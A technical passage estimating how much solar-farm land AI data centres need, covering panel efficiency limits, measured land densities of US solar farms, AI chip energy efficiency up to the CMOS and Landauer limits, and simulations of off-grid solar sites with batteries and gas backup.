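A panel's efficiency is the share of incoming sunlight that it turns into electricity under test conditions. New commercial panels are 22% to 25% efficient, according to *Solar Land Supply Constraints for Data Centers*, an unsigned compilation of published figures. The best laboratory cells are more efficient. In April 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reported 27.81% for a silicon cell and 34.85% for a tandem cell, which has a second light-absorbing layer, made of perovskite, on top of the silicon. Perovskites are crystals that are cheap to make but degrade faster than silicon.

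Physics limits the share of sunlight's energy that a solar cell can turn into electricity. Every semiconductor has an energy threshold. Light below the threshold passes through without producing current, and light above it produces current but loses its excess energy as heat. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser showed how to calculate the resulting limit, which is about 33.7% in ordinary sunlight for a cell with one ideal junction, the boundary that separates electric charges. Silicon's threshold is not quite ideal, and its limit is about 29.4%.

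A tandem cell wastes less sunlight because each layer absorbs the part of the spectrum that suits it. Two layers could reach an efficiency of about 45%, and an unlimited number about 68%. Concentrating sunlight with lenses or mirrors raises the limit for unlimited layers to 86.8%, but this works only with direct sunlight, so it is of little use under cloud.

The land needed is inversely proportional to panel efficiency if everything else stays the same. The areas below assume 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, a performance ratio of 0.8 and a ground coverage ratio of 0.3. The laboratory rows assume that a whole panel is as efficient as a single cell, so they slightly understate the land needed.

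| Panel or cell | Efficiency | Land for 1 GW average | Land saved compared with 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial panel, lower end | 22% | 95 km² | – |
| Commercial panel, upper end | 25% | 83 km² | 12% |
| Silicon cell, laboratory (April 2025) | 27.8% | 75 km² | 21% |
| Limit for one junction | 33.7% | 62 km² | 35% |
| Perovskite-silicon tandem, laboratory (April 2025) | 34.9% | 60 km² | 37% |
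| Limit for two junctions | 45% | 46 km² | 51% |
| Limit for unlimited junctions | 68% | 31 km² | 68% |

Silicon has little room to improve because the laboratory cell is already within two percentage points of the material's limit. Any large reduction in land use has to come from tandems, and forecasts of when they will reach solar farms vary widely. *Solar Land Supply Constraints for Data Centers* forecasts commercial panels with 27% to 30% efficiency by 2030, but it also cites an NREL projection of only 28% by 2050. Better panels are unlikely to halve the land that AI needs this decade, because that would mean raising efficiency from today's 22% to 44%, which is close to the limit for two junctions.

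### Measuring the land under solar farms

For years, most estimates of solar farms' land use went back to one study, by Ong, Campbell and colleagues (2013), *Land-Use Requirements for Solar Power Plants in the United States*. Bolinger and Bolinger found that many later papers took their figures from it, sometimes through other papers. One 2018 study, described in its title as "observation-based", used observed plant capacities but calculated the plants' areas from the 2013 densities. The 2013 sample was small because the industry was young, and it included plants not yet built.

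Bolinger and Bolinger replaced those figures with direct measurements. They started from LBNL's list of ground-mounted American plants above 5 megawatts AC and used satellite images to outline each plant's panels and nearby electrical equipment. Where plants stood side by side, they used older images and records of panel type to tell them apart. Their sample of 736 plants in 38 states totals 35.5 gigawatts of DC capacity and covers 92% of the plants that opened between 2007 and 2019. They then divided each plant's capacity and average yearly output by its area.

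| Median for plants that opened in 2019 | Fixed mounts | Tracking mounts |
|---|---|---|
| DC capacity per acre | 0.35 MW | 0.24 MW |
| Electricity per acre per year | 447 MWh | 394 MWh |
| Land power density | 12.6 W/m² | 11.1 W/m² |
| Land for 1 GW average | 79 km² | 90 km² |

Between 2011 and 2019, capacity per acre rose by 52% for fixed mounts and 43% for tracking mounts, mostly because panels became more efficient. Electricity per acre rose by only 33% and 25%, so each megawatt of panels produced about 13% less electricity in 2019 than in 2011, mainly because panels became cheap enough for developers to build in less sunny states. The trend in electricity per acre therefore understates how much the same site would gain from new panels.

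The results probably also apply outside the United States. Bolinger and Bolinger outlined a handful of plants in Chile, Australia and Europe, at similar distances from the equator, and all had capacities per acre within the American range for their mount type and year. They lacked good enough data on electricity output to repeat the whole comparison.

These land densities are well below the 40 watts that an idealised square metre of panel produces, mostly because of the space between rows. The ground coverage ratio (panel area divided by land area) is typically 0.4 to 0.5 with fixed mounts and 0.25 to 0.4 with tracking mounts. Dividing the measured densities by the middle of each range gives about 28 watts per square metre of panel for fixed mounts and 34 for tracking mounts. Both are below 40 largely because the panels of that period were only about 18% to 19% efficient, judging by the same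 ratios.

The idealised 12 watts per square metre of land, at a ground coverage ratio of 0.3, falls between the two measured medians partly by luck. The idealised panel is more efficient than the ones on those farms, but fixed-mount farms pack their panels more tightly than a ratio of 0.3. With 23%-efficient panels in the same layouts, the medians would rise to roughly 13 to 15 watts per square metre, and 1 gigawatt would take about 65 to 75 square kilometres.

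### Why tracking farms use more land

Trackers, which turn panels from east to west to follow the Sun, raise output but also lengthen the panels' shadows, because a panel facing a low Sun stands almost upright. Developers therefore leave wider gaps between the rows. Many trackers also "backtrack", tilting their panels flatter in the early morning and late afternoon to shorten the shadows so that the rows can be closer together.

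At the median, a megawatt of panels on a tracking farm produced about 29% more electricity than one on a fixed farm but took up 46% more land, so each megawatt-hour needed 13% more land. The tracking farms were mostly in sunnier places, which raised their output. At the same site, tracking would probably need more than 13% extra land per megawatt-hour.

Developers choose trackers anyway because land costs much less than panels. LBNL found that 99% of new projects in 2024 use them, and that tracking raises the capacity factor by more than five percentage points in the sunniest regions.

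The choice between trackers and fixed panels is less obvious for an array that must supply enough power in winter without the grid. Most trackers turn on a level axis that runs north to south, so their panels lie flat at noon. On the shortest day in Phoenix, a flat panel intercepts 55% of the noon sunlight, while a fixed panel tilted to match the latitude intercepts 92%. The tracker does better in the morning and afternoon, so the two would intercept about the same amount over the whole day if the air didn't weaken sunlight. But the air weakens low morning and evening sunlight the most, which reduces the tracker's total more. Trackers therefore help mainly in the brighter months, when an off-grid site already has power to spare.

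### Newer maps

A larger map of American solar farms, *Georectified polygon database of ground-mounted large-scale solar photovoltaic sites* (Fujita, Ancona and colleagues, 2023), outlines 3,699 arrays of 1 megawatt or more that were operating by the end of 2021. Analysts drew each outline by hand, within about 5 metres of the panels, and a second person checked it. The outlines include the spaces between rows and the access roads inside the array, but not buildings, batteries or other cleared land. The fourth version, *United States Large-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Database* (Fujita, Ancona and colleagues, 2026), was published in April 2026.

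Fujita, Hoen and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of U.S. photovoltaics*, used the database to study capacity per acre on farms from 2012 to 2021. Total capacity was the best single predictor of an array's area, but farms of equal capacity could occupy quite different areas, depending on their mounts, latitude, age, surroundings and the previous use of the land. A national median is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a new project, but too imprecise to replace a site plan.

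Area also depends on what the mapmaker counts. Levin, Forester and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in estimates of the footprint of large, ground-mounted photovoltaic solar energy*, compared three American datasets and concluded that they are not interchangeable because they define a solar farm's footprint differently. They also found little public data on the broader footprint, which matters most for wildlife. According to *Solar Land Supply Constraints for Data Centers*, the solar plants in the 2013 study by Ong and colleagues averaged 7.3 acres per megawatt AC for arrays, roads and buildings, and 8.9 acres, or 22% more, for everything inside the site boundary. Bolinger and Bolinger suggest multiplying the density by 0.75 if panels can go on only 75% of a site. This reduces a density of 12 watts per square metre to 9, which increases the area of a 1-gigawatt site from 83 to 111 square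 kilometres.

### From existing farms to a new site

Existing solar farms are not a random sample of American land. Wu (2026) modelled where developers build and found that being near transmission lines or substations, and near other projects, is critical. An off-grid data centre doesn't need a transmission line, so it could use remote desert that past developers avoided. That land might be sunnier than the average existing site, but might also be rougher. Most existing farms are on flat or levelled ground, so their densities are a poor guide to what hilly terrain would allow.

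The plants that Bolinger and Bolinger measured are also much smaller than a 1-gigawatt load would require. They average 48 megawatts of DC capacity. At a daily yield of 4.5 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of panels, the load needs 5.3 gigawatts, as much as 110 of those plants combined. A developer can fit a small plant around a wetland or a steep slope, but a single block of 80 square kilometres will usually contain several such obstacles. The buildable share of the site could then matter more than row spacing.

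The gaps between rows depend on the price of land as well as on how shadows fall. American developers spread their panels out because an extra acre usually costs less than the electricity they would otherwise lose to shading. Where land is scarce, a developer could nearly halve the area by raising the ground coverage ratio from 0.3 to 0.6, but the panels would shade each other more, especially in winter when the Sun is low.

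## How much computation a joule buys, now and at the physical limit

The training example so far assumes that a data centre performs 10^12 operations for each joule it draws. Chip makers advertise more than twenty times as many, which would shrink the calculated land area by the same factor. Most of the gap comes from number formats, idle time and the power used by equipment other than the chips.

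### What the specifications promise

Nvidia's data sheet for a board of eight B200 chips, from its Blackwell generation, lists 144 petaFLOP/s (144 × 10^15 operations per second) on 4-bit numbers, 72 on 8-bit and 36 on 16-bit. Each chip draws up to 1,000 watts, so the 4-bit rating is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP per joule.

Those ratings rely on sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia assumes that half of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are zero in a regular pattern, and counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Most large models don't have that pattern, so the dense rating, which counts only operations the chip performs, is a better guide. The B200's dense rating is half as high.

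Nvidia rates its next-generation chip, Rubin, at 4, 17.5 and 35 petaFLOP/s for dense computation on 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. Sharma puts the chip's maximum power draw at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, and the table uses 2 kilowatts.

| Chip (maximum power) | 16-bit, FLOP per joule | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (0.7 kW) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | – |
| B200 (1 kW) | 2.3 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^12 |
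| Rubin (about 2 kW) | 2 × 10^12 | 8.8 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| Google Ironwood (about 1 kW) | – | 4.6 × 10^12 | – |

Rubin's improvement is entirely in the low-precision formats. On 16-bit numbers it is at best level with the B200.

Google designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, a pod of 9,216 Ironwood TPUs performs 42.5 exaFLOP/s, or 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip. XPU.pub, a chip-analysis site, judges that Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell and matches its 8-bit speed, so the two are about equally efficient.

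Google's eighth-generation TPUs include a training chip, the TPU 8t, rated at 12.6 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit operations, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that Google says the new family doubles Ironwood's performance per watt. That would be about 9 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If Google compared 4-bit operations on the new chips with 8-bit ones on Ironwood, part of the gain comes from the lower precision.

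### Sharma's efficiency table

Sharma's estimate of 10^12 rests on a table of efficiencies, mostly peak figures with sparsity. Several rows don't match the specifications.

| Row in Sharma's table | Sharma, FLOP per joule | Specification or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, 64-bit | 5.9 × 10^10 | 6.1 × 10^10 |
| B200, 16-bit | 4 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| B200, 8-bit | 2 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^12 |
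| B200, 4-bit | 4 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| Rubin, 4-bit inference | 2.5 × 10^13 | 2.2–2.8 × 10^13 |
| Rubin, 4-bit training | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13, dense |

The 8-bit and 4-bit figures for the B200 are about twice what Nvidia's ratings allow. With the corrected 4-bit figure, the panels in the earlier training example would shrink to 0.16 square kilometres, not to 0.07. The correction also undermines Sharma's remark that Rubin is not strictly more efficient per chip than Blackwell, because Rubin is 20% to 50% ahead on sparse 4-bit operations. The last row mislabels a dense rating as sparse, which makes Rubin look worse for training than it is.

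None of this directly changes the 10^12 figure, because Sharma chose a value well below the peaks. Sharma's 2024 estimate deducts for cooling twice, and so does the paper's sensitivity formula, but its totals for whole civilisations do not.

### From rated speed to useful work

The speed of El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, depends heavily on the task. It reached 1.809 exaFLOP/s on the standard 64-bit benchmark, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), but only 17.41 petaFLOP/s, under 1% of that, on a benchmark that spends most of its time moving data. IT-Online reports 16.7 exaFLOP/s on a mixed-precision version of the standard benchmark, which runs 9.2 times faster because it uses shorter numbers wherever the calculation allows.

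Moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that the arithmetic of a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) and that a read from main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules per bit. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations.

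A chip comes close to its rated efficiency only if it uses each number many times after fetching it. At its dense 8-bit or 4-bit rating, Rubin performs about 900 operations for every number its memory can deliver. Training can reuse numbers that heavily because it processes many examples together. A chatbot writing replies for a few users has to reread its weights for each token and does little arithmetic with them. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic varies substantially between AI agents' tasks, so one efficiency figure cannot describe all inference.

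The chips also share the site's power with other equipment. An eight-chip Nvidia B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, of which the GPUs account for 8 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the combined maximum power of its AI chips. The table applies that ratio to a B200. It also assumes 50% utilisation, the middle of the 45–55% range from Litowitz and colleagues, and an average draw of three-quarters of the maximum, as in the Grok 4 estimate.

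| Step, for a B200 | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Advertised 4-bit rating, with sparsity | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| Dense operations only | 9 × 10^12 |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 4-bit | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| Power for the whole site | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Half the rated speed | 5.6 × 10^11 |
| Three quarters of maximum power | 7.5 × 10^11 |

The result is 1/24 of the advertised figure. Training on 8-bit numbers would double the result to 1.5 × 10^12, so 10^12 is a reasonable round figure for a Blackwell data centre.

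An estimate of 10^12 FLOP per joule is too generous for older hardware. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips ran at half their 16-bit rating. It used 310 gigawatt-hours, which works out to about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The average for the world's stock of AI chips is probably below 10^12 as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, drawing over 10 gigawatts before overheads. At peak speed on 8-bit numbers, that is about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, or 1.5 × 10^12 after doubling the power to cover the rest of the site. If the chips run at half speed and the site draws three-quarters of that power, the figure drops to 10^12, and any work on 16-bit numbers lowers it further.

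Nvidia also publishes a rating for a complete 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. This allows 2,500 watts per GPU for everything on the site, barely more than the chip's maximum power draw. Nvidia probably assumes that the chips run below full power, in which case they may not all reach their rated speed at the same time. With Epoch AI's ratio of two, the site would hold about 25,000 GPUs and its rating would fall to 10^12 FLOP per joule, before any allowance for idle time.

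Tokens per joule can improve faster than operations per joule, because faster memory and networking can raise token output without any change in the arithmetic rating. Each Rubin chip has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a B200. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from a Blackwell system, for one model with long prompts. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post, gives a more cautious guess of 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the preceding system on most work without special tuning. The gain per joule would be smaller than that if Rubin draws more power.

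### Why area keeps growing

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the 16-bit efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. Similarly, *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) calculates that the energy per 16-bit operation on Nvidia's data-centre chips fell by about 31% a year, which means 45% more operations per joule. In each chip's lowest-precision format, the energy per operation fell by 42% a year. Both studies use manufacturers' ratings rather than measurements of the chips in use.

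Efficiency has improved more slowly than average since 2020. Energy per trillion 16-bit operations fell elevenfold between 2016 and 2020, from 14.14 joules on the P100 to 1.28 on the A100, but only threefold over the next four years, to 0.44 joules on the B200. Rubin needs roughly 0.45 to 0.58 joules. Recent progress therefore depends on how many calculations developers can move to 8 or 4 bits, and that can't continue for long because few bits are left to remove.

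Efficiency measured on real machines is also improving more slowly, at least for scientific work. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists a record of 73.28 billion 64-bit operations per joule in June 2026. The best in 2023 was about 65 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The slowdown is partly because chip makers now put little effort into 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely uses. Rubin's 64-bit rating is lower than the B200's, even though Rubin draws about twice the power.

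*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the peak 16-bit efficiency of whole AI supercomputers, including the power their buildings need, rose 34% a year between 2019 and 2025. The power needs of the leading machines doubled every year over that period.

Demand for computation has grown much faster than efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Because efficiency rises only 1.4-fold a year, the power draw of each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year, and so does the solar-panel area needed to run them.

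Computation for frontier training grows even faster, about fivefold a year. With efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, the energy per run should grow 3.6-fold, but the power draw of those runs has only doubled each year, according to Ostrovsky. Longer runs and lower-precision formats probably explain most of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months, so the area needed for the largest site grows slightly faster than the area for a training run.

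### The limit for present chip technology

Almost all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) circuits, which represent bits as electric charge and switch them with transistors. Ho and colleagues, then mostly at Epoch AI, estimated the best efficiency such circuits could reach. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

Energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

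A wire's capacitance is the charge it stores per volt. An ordinary circuit charges the wire from the power supply and then drains it, losing the energy as heat each time.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Thermodynamic minimum plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 300-transistor multiplier with a tenth of its transistors active, up to ten times its size with all of them active |
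| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | One per switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Laboratory circuits, up to industry forecasts |

Lowering the voltage saves energy because the energy needed to switch a transistor scales with the square of the voltage. But at very low voltages, transistors don't switch fully off, and current leaks through them. Ho and colleagues reject the theoretical minimum of about 0.036 volts because correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving. They leave leakage out of their final model because they found it negligible at the voltages they consider.

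With each input at the geometric midpoint of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the efficiency each time, allowing for some unknown correlation between inputs. The results centre on 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

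To convert this to 16-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues divide by 16, because a simple multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's rating and 130 times the B200's. In their summary, they put the plausible room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

The chips are further from the limit with 4-bit numbers. Moving from 16 bits to 4 makes the B200 only four times as efficient, rather than the sixteen times assumed in the model. The limit is therefore 520 times the B200's dense 4-bit rating and about 270 times Rubin's. Either the multipliers use a small part of these chips' energy, or designers have more to gain at low precision than at high.

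The estimate is probably optimistic for a working AI system. It treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as representative, which leaves out most of the energy needed to reach main memory. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs, and nobody knows how much of that overhead a practical chip could eliminate. However, the model excludes optical links, memory that does its own arithmetic, and circuits that recover their charge, all of which might do better than the estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the estimate to set its ceiling on hardware, so that ceiling is subject to the same uncertainties.

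### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified a minimum amount of heat that any technology must release when it erases information. Erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states are possible, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

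At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

The limit falls in proportion to temperature, and Sharma mentions running chips cold as one way to get past the room-temperature figure. On Earth, refrigeration would cancel the gain. A chip at 150 kelvin could erase a bit with half the energy needed at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the same amount of energy again to pump the resulting heat into surroundings at 300 kelvin.

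Converting erasures per joule into operations per joule requires another assumption, about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought, a research group, assumes 10 for an 8-bit operation in a rough note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It reasons that the operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, then adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above Forethought's figure of 10^13 for current chips.

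Ten erasures is too few for an ordinary circuit. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has 16 AND gates with one output each and 12 adders with two each, for a total of 40 outputs. Each new multiplication overwrites the values that the previous one left on those outputs, and an ordinary circuit doesn't recover them. The same layout for 8-bit whole numbers has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, for a total of 176 outputs. An 8-bit floating-point multiplier is smaller, since it multiplies only some of the bits and adds the rest, but the addition that normally follows needs more gates. A range of 40 to 180 erasures is more realistic, though it still excludes the gates inside each adder.

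Forethought's count fits a circuit that recovers all its intermediate values and erases only the net loss of information between inputs and output. Such a circuit already runs most of its steps reversibly, although Forethought presents the figure as a limit for non-reversible machines. A circuit that can work in reverse can also go below ten. The basic step in a neural network multiplies a by b and adds the product to a running total. If the circuit still has a and b, it can subtract the product to recover the old total, so apart from rounding, the step doesn't need to erase anything.

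At the Landauer minimum, random thermal motion would constantly flip bits, and Ho and colleagues estimate that storing them reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. With 40 to 176 erasures per FLOP, that gives between 2 × 10^16 and 9 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. An irreversible machine could therefore improve on Forethought's starting point by roughly three to five orders of magnitude, instead of six and a half.

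### Reversible computing

A reversible circuit keeps enough information to recover its input from its output. Because it erases nothing, the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for its steps.

Besides avoiding erasure, the circuit has to stop wasting the energy stored on its wires. When an ordinary circuit connects a wire abruptly to the supply, it loses half the energy drawn, however low the wire's resistance. Raising the voltage gradually loses much less, and a suitable circuit can return most of the stored charge to the supply afterwards. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The loss is roughly proportional to speed, so taking ten times as long over each step cuts the loss to about a tenth.

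Running chips more slowly saves energy, but if each chip runs ten times slower, the data centre needs ten times as many to finish on time. Leakage also continues throughout each step, so longer steps waste more energy, and beyond some point this waste exceeds the saving.

The circuit must also hold intermediate results until it can undo them. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a machine could compute an answer, copy it, then run backwards to return its working memory to its initial state without erasing information. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires space for all the intermediate values. Schemes that use less space repeat more of the work. Ho and colleagues leave adiabatic chips out of their model because, they say, the chips would need substantial redesign to keep signals in step.

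At current prices, using more, slower chips to save electricity isn't worthwhile. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000. Replacing it with ten slower chips at the same price each would cost an extra $270,000 and save at most $2,700 of electricity. Reversible computing would make sense only if chips became extremely cheap compared with power, or if no more power were available at any price.

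### The same training run at each limit

Every row of the table uses the same training run of 10^27 operations. The table spreads the run over 100 days and assumes 12 watts per square metre of solar-farm land, as before. The rows for the limits leave out cooling and idle time.

| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Energy | Average power | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 site, 16-bit, sustained | 4 × 10^11 | 690 GWh | 290 MW | 24 km² |
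| Round figure for a Blackwell site | 10^12 | 278 GWh | 116 MW | 9.6 km² |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 0.96 GWh | 400 kW | 33,000 m² |
| CMOS limit, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 59 MWh | 25 kW | 2,100 m² |
| Landauer limit with ordinary logic and a reliability margin, 8-bit | 2 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 | 0.3–14 MWh | 0.13–5.8 kW | 11–490 m² |
| Forethought's estimate, 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 | 9 kWh | 4 W | 0.3 m² |

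At the 16-bit CMOS limit, the solar farm would be a square about 180 metres on a side, down from about three kilometres. If chips at that limit fell as far short of their rating as the B200 does, the farm would need three times as much land, about a tenth of a square kilometre. By Forethought's estimate, part of a single panel would be enough.

If efficiency improved 40% a year, it would take about 14 years to get from the B200's 16-bit rating to the CMOS limit, and Rubin has not improved on the B200's 16-bit efficiency. Going from the Blackwell site to the 16-bit limit would cut the land needed for a given amount of computation 290-fold, but computation growing 2.5-fold a year would cancel that saving in a little over six years.

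## Simulations of data centres that run on solar power day and night

A solar farm of about 83 square kilometres would generate as much electricity in a year as a 1-gigawatt data centre uses. To run through nights and cloudy spells without a grid connection, the site also needs batteries, plus extra panels or a second source of power. Engineers work out how much of each it needs by simulating the site hour by hour. These simulations give solar-farm areas of about 90 to 710 square kilometres per gigawatt, depending mostly on the worst local weather and whether the site has backup generators.

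### How the simulations work

A simulation starts with hourly sunlight and temperature for one location, usually for a "typical year" pieced together from representative months in decades of records. These give the output of each megawatt of panels in each of the year's 8,760 hours. In every hour, solar power goes first to the data centre and any surplus charges the battery. Once the battery is full, the rest goes to waste. When the panels fall short, the battery discharges:

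- Sunny hour: stored energy rises by surplus × charging efficiency
- Dark hour: stored energy falls by shortfall ÷ discharging efficiency

If the battery runs out, generators start or the chips stop. Reliability is the share of hours in which the site has full power.

The designer then repeats the simulation with other sizes of array, battery and generator, and keeps the cheapest mix that is reliable enough. According to *Optimizing Microgrid Composition for Sustainable Data Centers* (2025), many studies automate this search, but their planning models are not designed for data centres.

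### What the darkest day requires

Vernon's 2024 model of a 100-megawatt site is simpler than most, and it shows clearly why the last few percent of reliability take so much land. The battery holds 18 hours of supply, enough for a night, and carries nothing over from one day to the next. The panels must therefore generate a full day's electricity even on the darkest day of the year:

Panels per megawatt of load = 24 hours ÷ that day's yield (kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of panels)

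On the darkest day in the San Antonio weather file, a kilowatt of panels generates 0.57 kilowatt-hours, so each megawatt of load needs 42 megawatts of panels. Vernon also sized arrays for sites where diesel generators help on the worst days. The land figures below assume 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, which is typical of solar farms whose panels track the Sun.

| City | Darkest day's yield (kWh per kW) | Panels for 100 MW, no generators | Land per GW | Panels for 100 MW, with generators | Land per GW |
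|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson | 1.6 | 1,477 MW | 249 km² | 583 MW | 98 km² |
| Yuma | 1.4 | 1,773 MW | 299 km² | 526 MW | 89 km² |
| El Paso | 0.8 | 3,017 MW | 509 km² | 606 MW | 102 km² |
| San Antonio | 0.6 | 4,216 MW | 711 km² | 851 MW | 144 km² |

Generators reduce the size of the array needed by about 60% in Tucson, which matches the figure Patel quoted to Handmer, and by 80% in San Antonio. Without generators, most of the panels would be little used on ordinary days. At a capacity factor of 25%, the larger San Antonio array could generate more than ten times what the site uses in a year, so over 90% of its potential output would be wasted.

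The no-generator figures are probably too high, because a real battery would carry surplus over from sunny days. In San Antonio, the smaller array covers a fifth of the load on the darkest day, and 19 more hours of storage could cover the rest. At Vernon's price of $350 per kilowatt-hour, that storage would cost about $6,700 per kilowatt of load. Using extra panels instead would cost about $20,000 per kilowatt of load, even at $600 per kilowatt of panels, the lower price Vernon considers possible without grid equipment. Dark days often come in a row, so a real site would need more than 19 extra hours of storage, but it would still need fewer panels.

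Other simplifications make the arrays too small. The published code deducts nothing for dirt, shading, wiring or battery losses. It also uses a single typical year, which leaves out the worst weather. Vernon acknowledges that a longer record would give larger arrays.

Vernon's estimate that generators supply about 1% of the year's electricity also looks too low, because the code adds up solar output on the 50 darkest days instead of the shortfall. In San Antonio the shortfall is 80% of the load on the darkest day and disappears by the fifty-first darkest. If it shrinks steadily in between, generators supply about 5% of the year's electricity, or less if only a few days are very dark.

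### Adding a share of gas

In December 2024, Kyle Baranko and four colleagues published a white paper, *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, on solar sites with gas backup. They worked at Paces, which makes software for finding energy sites, the developer Scale Microgrids, and the payments company Stripe. Duncan Campbell of Scale Microgrids told Heatmap, a climate news site, that the team modelled hourly power flows for many solar, battery and generator sizes, in steps of 50 megawatts. Ecosyste.ms' *offgridai* describes the paper's free calculator. One of its examples is a 100-megawatt data centre near El Paso with 250 megawatts of panels, 100 megawatts of batteries and 125 megawatts of generators.

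| Power source | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Large off-grid gas turbines | $86 |
| 44% solar, the rest gas | $93 |
| 90% solar, the rest gas | $109 |
| Restarted Three Mile Island nuclear plant (estimate) | $130 |

Raising the solar share adds about $0.16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of power for each percentage point up to 44%, and about $0.35 for each point between 44% and 90%. Zeke Hausfather of Stripe told Heatmap that costs rise steeply as the share approaches 100%, because of a few long cloudy spells. At 90% solar, power for a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $200 million a year more than with gas alone. That is 0.4% of the roughly $50 billion its GPUs would cost at Handmer's prices.

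These designs still include generators with 125% of the data centre's capacity. Hausfather expected them to be at least 99% reliable, which allows up to 88 hours of lost power a year. Data centres that serve customers have traditionally aimed for 99.999%, which allows about five minutes a year.

Paces also searched the Southwest for land that could hold such sites. pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that the parcels could support 1,200 gigawatts, that all are close enough to gas pipelines for backup, and that 95% are privately owned. In North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, Baranko and colleagues compare this capacity with a forecast of 30 to 300 gigawatts of AI demand by 2030. If every site used the 90% solar design, at about 102 square kilometres per gigawatt, 1,200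 gigawatts would cover 122,000 square kilometres, or more than a sixth of Texas. The search is good evidence that enough suitable land exists, but it can't show how many owners would sell or lease, or how neighbours would react.

Reinhardt (2025) adopts the 90% solar design without adding a simulation, and mainly lists what engineers still have to prove. The software to run millions of panels, batteries and generators as one reliable system does not exist yet, and electrical disturbances have already forced grid operators to cut the output of large solar farms. A 500-megawatt site would cost $25–30 billion to build and fill with chips, which is too much to spend on a test. Reinhardt therefore proposes running a 1-megawatt site for several months, repeating the trial with deliberate faults, and then doing the same at 10 and 100 megawatts.

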